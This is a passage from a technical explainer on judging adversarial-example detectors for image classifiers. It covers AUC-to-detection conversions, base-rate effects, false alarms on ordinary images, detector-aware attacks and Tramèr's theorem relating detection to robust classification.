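3. Find the share of attacked scores above the threshold, which is Φ(d − t).

On the Wide-ResNet, A4D had an AUC of 99.67% for PGD and 78.03% for Carlini–Wagner. These imply the following detection rates:

| AUC | d | 5% false positives | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
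| 99.67% | 3.84 | 98.6% | 93.5% | 77% | 55% |
| 78.03% | 1.09 | 29% | 11% | 2.3% | 0.4% |

The AUCs differ by a factor of about 1.3, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the detector catches more than eight times as many PGD images.

The assumption of equal spread matters most for the lower AUC. At 1% false positives, an AUC of 78.03% implies a detection rate of 38% if the attacked scores are twice as spread out as the clean ones, but 0.2% if they are half as spread out. For an AUC of 99.67%, the corresponding rates are 97% and 92%.

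Real scores may not follow bell curves. Suppose 1% of clean images score higher than a third of the attacked images. The AUC can still be 99.67%, but at a false-positive rate just under 1% the detector catches only 67% of attacks. This is the lowest detection rate possible with that AUC at a 1% false-positive rate. With an AUC of 78%, the detector might catch no attacks at that rate. A detection rate measured at a stated false-positive rate is therefore better evidence than one calculated from an AUC.

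Measured rates are uncertain. A detector that flags 5 of 500 clean photographs has a measured false-positive rate of 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The measured rate is also too low if the researchers chose the threshold using the same photographs.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a system receives a million images, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector catches 99% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. In general, if a share π of the images are adversarial, R is the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

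πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

For the same million images, four detectors would give these results:

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false positives | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| AUC of 99.67%, 1% false positives | about 93 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| AUC of 78.03%, 1% false positives | about 11 | 9,999 | 0.1% |
| 99% detection, 0.01% false positives | 99 | 100 | 50% |

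Many experiments use equal numbers of clean and attacked images. With 1,000 of each, the first detector would raise 990 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be real. Accuracy, precision and F1 scores from such a test do not apply to a system where attacks are rare.

The detector in the last row is much harder to build, because it would need an AUC of about 99.999% if the scores of clean and adversarial images followed bell curves of equal spread. Its false-positive rate is also hard to confirm. When a detector raises no false alarms on n clean images, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so confirming a rate below 0.01% takes around 30,000 clean images with no false alarms. The ImageNet validation set is large enough, but many detector tests use a few hundred or a few thousand photographs.

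Ten thousand false alarms may be acceptable if each one only sends an image to a slower classifier, but they are a serious problem if each one blocks a customer or needs human review. At 30 seconds per image, a person would need about 83 hours to review them all.

Requiring a second detector to agree with the first can help. If both have the same error rates and their mistakes are unrelated, 98 correct alarms and about 100 false ones remain. In practice the mistakes are probably related, because a grainy or unusual photograph can trigger both.

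### False alarms from ordinary pictures

The calculations so far assume that the system's clean images resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Many won't, and the effect depends on what the detector measures:

- **Compression** adds rounding errors and faint edges between 8×8 blocks. A detector that looks for unusual fine detail may mistake these for a perturbation, especially if its clean reference images were of higher quality.
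- **Blur** removes fine detail, so a noise detector may raise fewer alarms and also miss more attacks. But blur can make the classifier less certain, and a detector that looks for images near the decision boundary may then flag more clean pictures.
- **Unfamiliar photographs**, such as medical scans or pictures from a new camera, may have features far from those of the reference images. Detectors based on density or distance treat this as a sign of attack.

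A small shift in the scores of clean images can greatly increase the false-positive rate. With a threshold of 2.33, raising those scores by half a standard deviation increases the rate from 1% to 3.4%, and a full standard deviation increases it to 9.2%. If the larger shift affects only a tenth of the million images, total false positives rise from about 10,000 to 18,000.

Batch tests have the same weakness, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

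A tester should set the threshold once, then measure the false-positive rate separately on recompressed, blurred and unfamiliar images. An average over all of them could hide that the detector rejects nearly every image from some group of users.

### An attacker who knows the detector

Tramèr (2021) notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that many published detectors failed when researchers re-tested them against attackers who knew how the detectors worked. A detector with a high detection rate against standard attacks may still fail such a test, because that rate was measured only on the images those attacks produced.

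If each value in a 224×224 colour photograph may move up or down by as many as 8 brightness steps, it has 17 possible settings, or fewer if it is near black or white. This allows about 17^150,528 images, a number with more than 185,000 digits. A test with ten attacks checks ten of these images per photograph. To support a security claim, the detector must catch every allowed image that fools the classifier, because an attacker needs only one that it misses.

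The difference between bounded and optimised attacks matters less when the attacker knows the detector. Neither kind of attack is designed to lower the detector's score. Large perturbations, overshoot and closeness to the decision boundary are side effects that a detector can use only while the attacker has no reason to avoid them. An attacker who knows the detector need not use either standard method, so the detection rates on the two kinds no longer predict how well the detector will do against that attacker.

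Results against standard attacks are still useful because they show what a detector responds to and how it might perform against someone who downloads an attack program and runs it unchanged. Papers should report these results separately from security tests. Vashagh and Razavi-Far do this by distinguishing attacks used in the detector's training, attacks left out of training and attacks made with knowledge of the detector.

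An attack described as "white-box" may target only the classifier, so a reader should check whether the term also covers the detector. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's ordinary tests, the attacker has the classifier's image encoder, class descriptions and gradients, but the attack's loss has no term for the detector.

A detection rate measured against a detector-aware attack is an upper limit on the rate against a stronger one. USAD's power of 0.818 against such an attack, on batches of 10 images, is one such limit. Tramèr gives a clearer example from the tests of JTLA, which compares an image's neighbours at each layer. On MNIST, JTLA reportedly missed at most 5% of detector-aware attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, at a false-positive rate of up to 20%. But that budget is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of a different class, so an attacker could often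 replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could recognise as altered. The attack in the test must therefore have been far from the strongest possible.

Some detectors are especially hard to test. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation when they classify an image. Designs that break these rules often make attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. Detectors that add random noise, shuffle patches or attack the image again would break at least one of the rules, so the failure of a standard attack against them is weak evidence of security.

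### Tramèr's theorem

Suppose one team claims that its classifier is 90% accurate under any ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 4/255. Another team claims 90% for perturbations of up to 8/255, but its system may reject an image instead of labelling it. Tramèr proves that the second claim implies the first if computing time is unlimited, even though the second sounds easier to achieve because the system only has to detect that something is wrong.

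Treat the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a photograph at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It gives the clean photograph the correct label.
- It either rejects every altered version within distance ε or gives it the correct label.

The theorem says that if a system is robust at distance ε on some share of photographs, someone can use it to build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share. The new classifier works as follows:

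1. Run the system on the image. If the system gives a label, use that label.
2. If the system rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and use that image's label. If there is none, guess.

To see why this works, take a clean photograph x on which the system is robust, and an altered version x̂ within ε/2 of it. If the system accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is also within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search is certain to find an accepted image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different image x′ instead. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to x′ is at most

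ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The system is robust at that distance, so if it accepts x′, it must label x′ correctly. The new classifier is therefore right in every case.

In a simplified example, each image is a single number. The clean dog photograph is at 0, and the system is robust up to a distance of 8. It labels everything from 0 to 3 "dog", rejects everything above 3 and up to 8, and labels everything above 8 "wolf". If the attacker submits 4, the system rejects it, and the classifier searches within a distance of 4, from 0 to 8. Every accepted image in that range is labelled "dog", so the classifier answers correctly. If the attacker submits 5, the search runs from 1 to 9 and may find a "wolf" first. The classifier's guarantee therefore extends only to a distance of 4, half the system's 8.

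Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The theorem also works in reverse, so a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects any image with a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. If an altered image within ε of the original passed this check with a wrong label, every image within ε/2 of it would have the same wrong label, including the point halfway to the original. But the robust classifier must label that point correctly, so no such altered image can exist. The disadvantage is that the detector also rejects clean photographs on which the classifier is not robust.

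Both constructions are impractical because they require searching an enormous set of images. But defences with mathematical guarantees show a similar factor of two. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr compares a classifier that has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255 to a separately developed detector that has 37% at 8/255. The guaranteed accuracies are 33% for the classifier at 8/255 and 32% for the detector at 16/255.

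### Checking a claim against the best classifiers

To use the theorem, a reader first estimates the share of photographs on which the system is robust. Tramèr uses a simple lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false-positive rate − missed attacks − classifier's error on clean images.

The bound is conservative because it may count the same photograph more than once. Calculating it requires error rates at a specific threshold, so Tramèr left out papers that report only an AUC.

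On CIFAR-10, JTLA had a false-positive rate of up to 20% and missed up to 19% of detector-aware attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 4, and the classifier's error was 5%. If the missed-attack rate held for every possible attack, there would be a classifier with an accuracy of at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56% at an ℓ2 distance of 2. The best one Tramèr knew of had 10%.

Tramèr checked 14 published detectors in this way and found that 12 implied a classifier well beyond the best available. Four of the detectors from earlier sections were among the 14:

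| Detector | Dataset and distance | Implied accuracy at half the distance | Best classifier at half the distance, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, ℓ2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Log-odds test (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Most of the papers measured detection only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those rates as estimates for the worst case. The check therefore tests whether a result can be read as a claim of security. Failing it doesn't cast doubt on the narrower claim that a detector catches ordinary PGD images. The log-odds test passes the check, but passing is not evidence that the test is secure.

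For ImageNet, the last column needs updating. *RobustBench* remains the usual reference, and *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its 30 ImageNet models from it. The best network in RobustBench's downloadable collection has 78.62% accuracy on clean images and 59.68% under AutoAttack at 4/255. An ordinary ResNet-50 in the same collection has 76.52% on clean images and 0% under attack.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a higher figure in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Adversarial training means attacking the training images during training and teaching the network to label them correctly. Wang and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters, first on small images with two-step attacks, then on full-size images with three-step attacks. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 83.9% on clean images.

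The constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector, so for a detector trained only on ImageNet-1K, the fairer comparison is a network trained on the same data. The best such network in Wang and colleagues' comparison reached 59.6%. Their own network also learned from more than a billion web images. A claim that implies more than 60% at 4/255 therefore deserves close scrutiny, and one that implies more than 71% would be a remarkable advance even for a detector trained on far more data.

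Readers can check a detection rate claimed at 8/255 against classifiers' accuracy at 4/255. Suppose a detector is attached to a classifier with 80% clean accuracy, and its false-positive rate and share of missed attacks add up to less than 9 percentage points against every attack at 8/255. This implies a classifier with more than 71% accuracy at 4/255. Many published detection rates at 8/255 would meet this condition if taken as worst-case results.

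Three precautions make the comparison more reliable:

- **Use the same attack.** On 11 ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), PGD left between 2.3 and 6.0 percentage points more accuracy than AutoAttack.
- **Ignore small gaps.** That study used 1,000 images, and its AutoAttack accuracies for the same networks are up to about two points higher than those in RobustBench.
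- **Use the right distance.** A claim at 4/255 needs a classifier's accuracy at 2/255. If only the 4/255 figure is available, the accuracy at 2/255 lies somewhere between it and the clean accuracy.

The check is much less useful for optimised attacks, which have no fixed ε. The reader can take a distance from the reported norms, but it is often very small. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average ℓ2 norm of 0.32 for its easiest ImageNet targets, so detecting everything at that distance would imply a classifier robust at only 0.16. Wang and colleagues' network already keeps 70.4% accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 2, so feature squeezing's 67% at a distance of 0.5 no longer exceeds the best available result, as it did in 2021. A claim about small optimised perturbations can therefore pass the check even if the detector is easy to evade.

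The theorem also doesn't apply directly to batch tests, because these do not decide whether to accept each image.

Even a large gap doesn't prove a claim false. The constructed classifier may use unlimited computing time, and Tramèr does not know whether that could make classifiers more robust. He doubts it, because robustness appears to be limited mainly by data. Adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty is in extending that robustness to new images. Wang and colleagues' results support this view weakly, since adding a larger dataset without training for longer raised one network's accuracy under PGD only from 55.0% to 56.1%.

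### Questions to ask about a result

Suppose researchers claim that their detector "finds 90% of adversarial images on ImageNet with 1% false positives". They tested it with 500 clean photographs and a classifier that is 80% accurate. They used FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack, all at 8/255, and an attack labelled "CW".

1. *What is the rate for each attack?* The detector caught 99% of images from each of the first four attacks and 54% from "CW". The average of 90% depends mainly on how many bounded attacks the researchers included.
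2. *Is "CW" an optimised attack?* If its settings include κ and a search over c, it probably is. If they give only ε and a few steps, all five attacks are bounded and the claim has no evidence about optimised ones.
3. *Are the two sets of images comparable?* The researchers do not report norms or say whether they rounded the pixel values and removed photographs the classifier already got wrong. The gap between 99% and 54% could come from perturbation size, and even the 54% could come from fractional pixel values.
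4. *How certain is the false-positive rate?* It rests on five false alarms, so the true rate could be more than 2%.
5. *How would the detector perform in use?* Among a million images with 50 PGD attacks and 50 "CW" attacks, it would catch about 76 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Compressed or unfamiliar pictures could add thousands more.
6. *Did the attacker know about the detector?* The researchers call their attacks white-box, but the attacks used only the classifier's gradients. The results therefore provide no evidence of security against someone who knows the detector.
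7. *What would the claim imply about classification?* For the bounded attacks, the bound is 100 − 1 − 1 − 20 = 78% at 8/255. If it held for every attack, there would be a classifier with 78% accuracy at 4/255, well above both 60% and 71%. The 99% is therefore very unlikely to hold against the strongest possible attack.

The evidence supports only the claim that, when attacks weren't designed to evade it, the detector caught 99% of images from four standard bounded attacks at 8/255 and 54% of those from a "CW" attack of unknown size.
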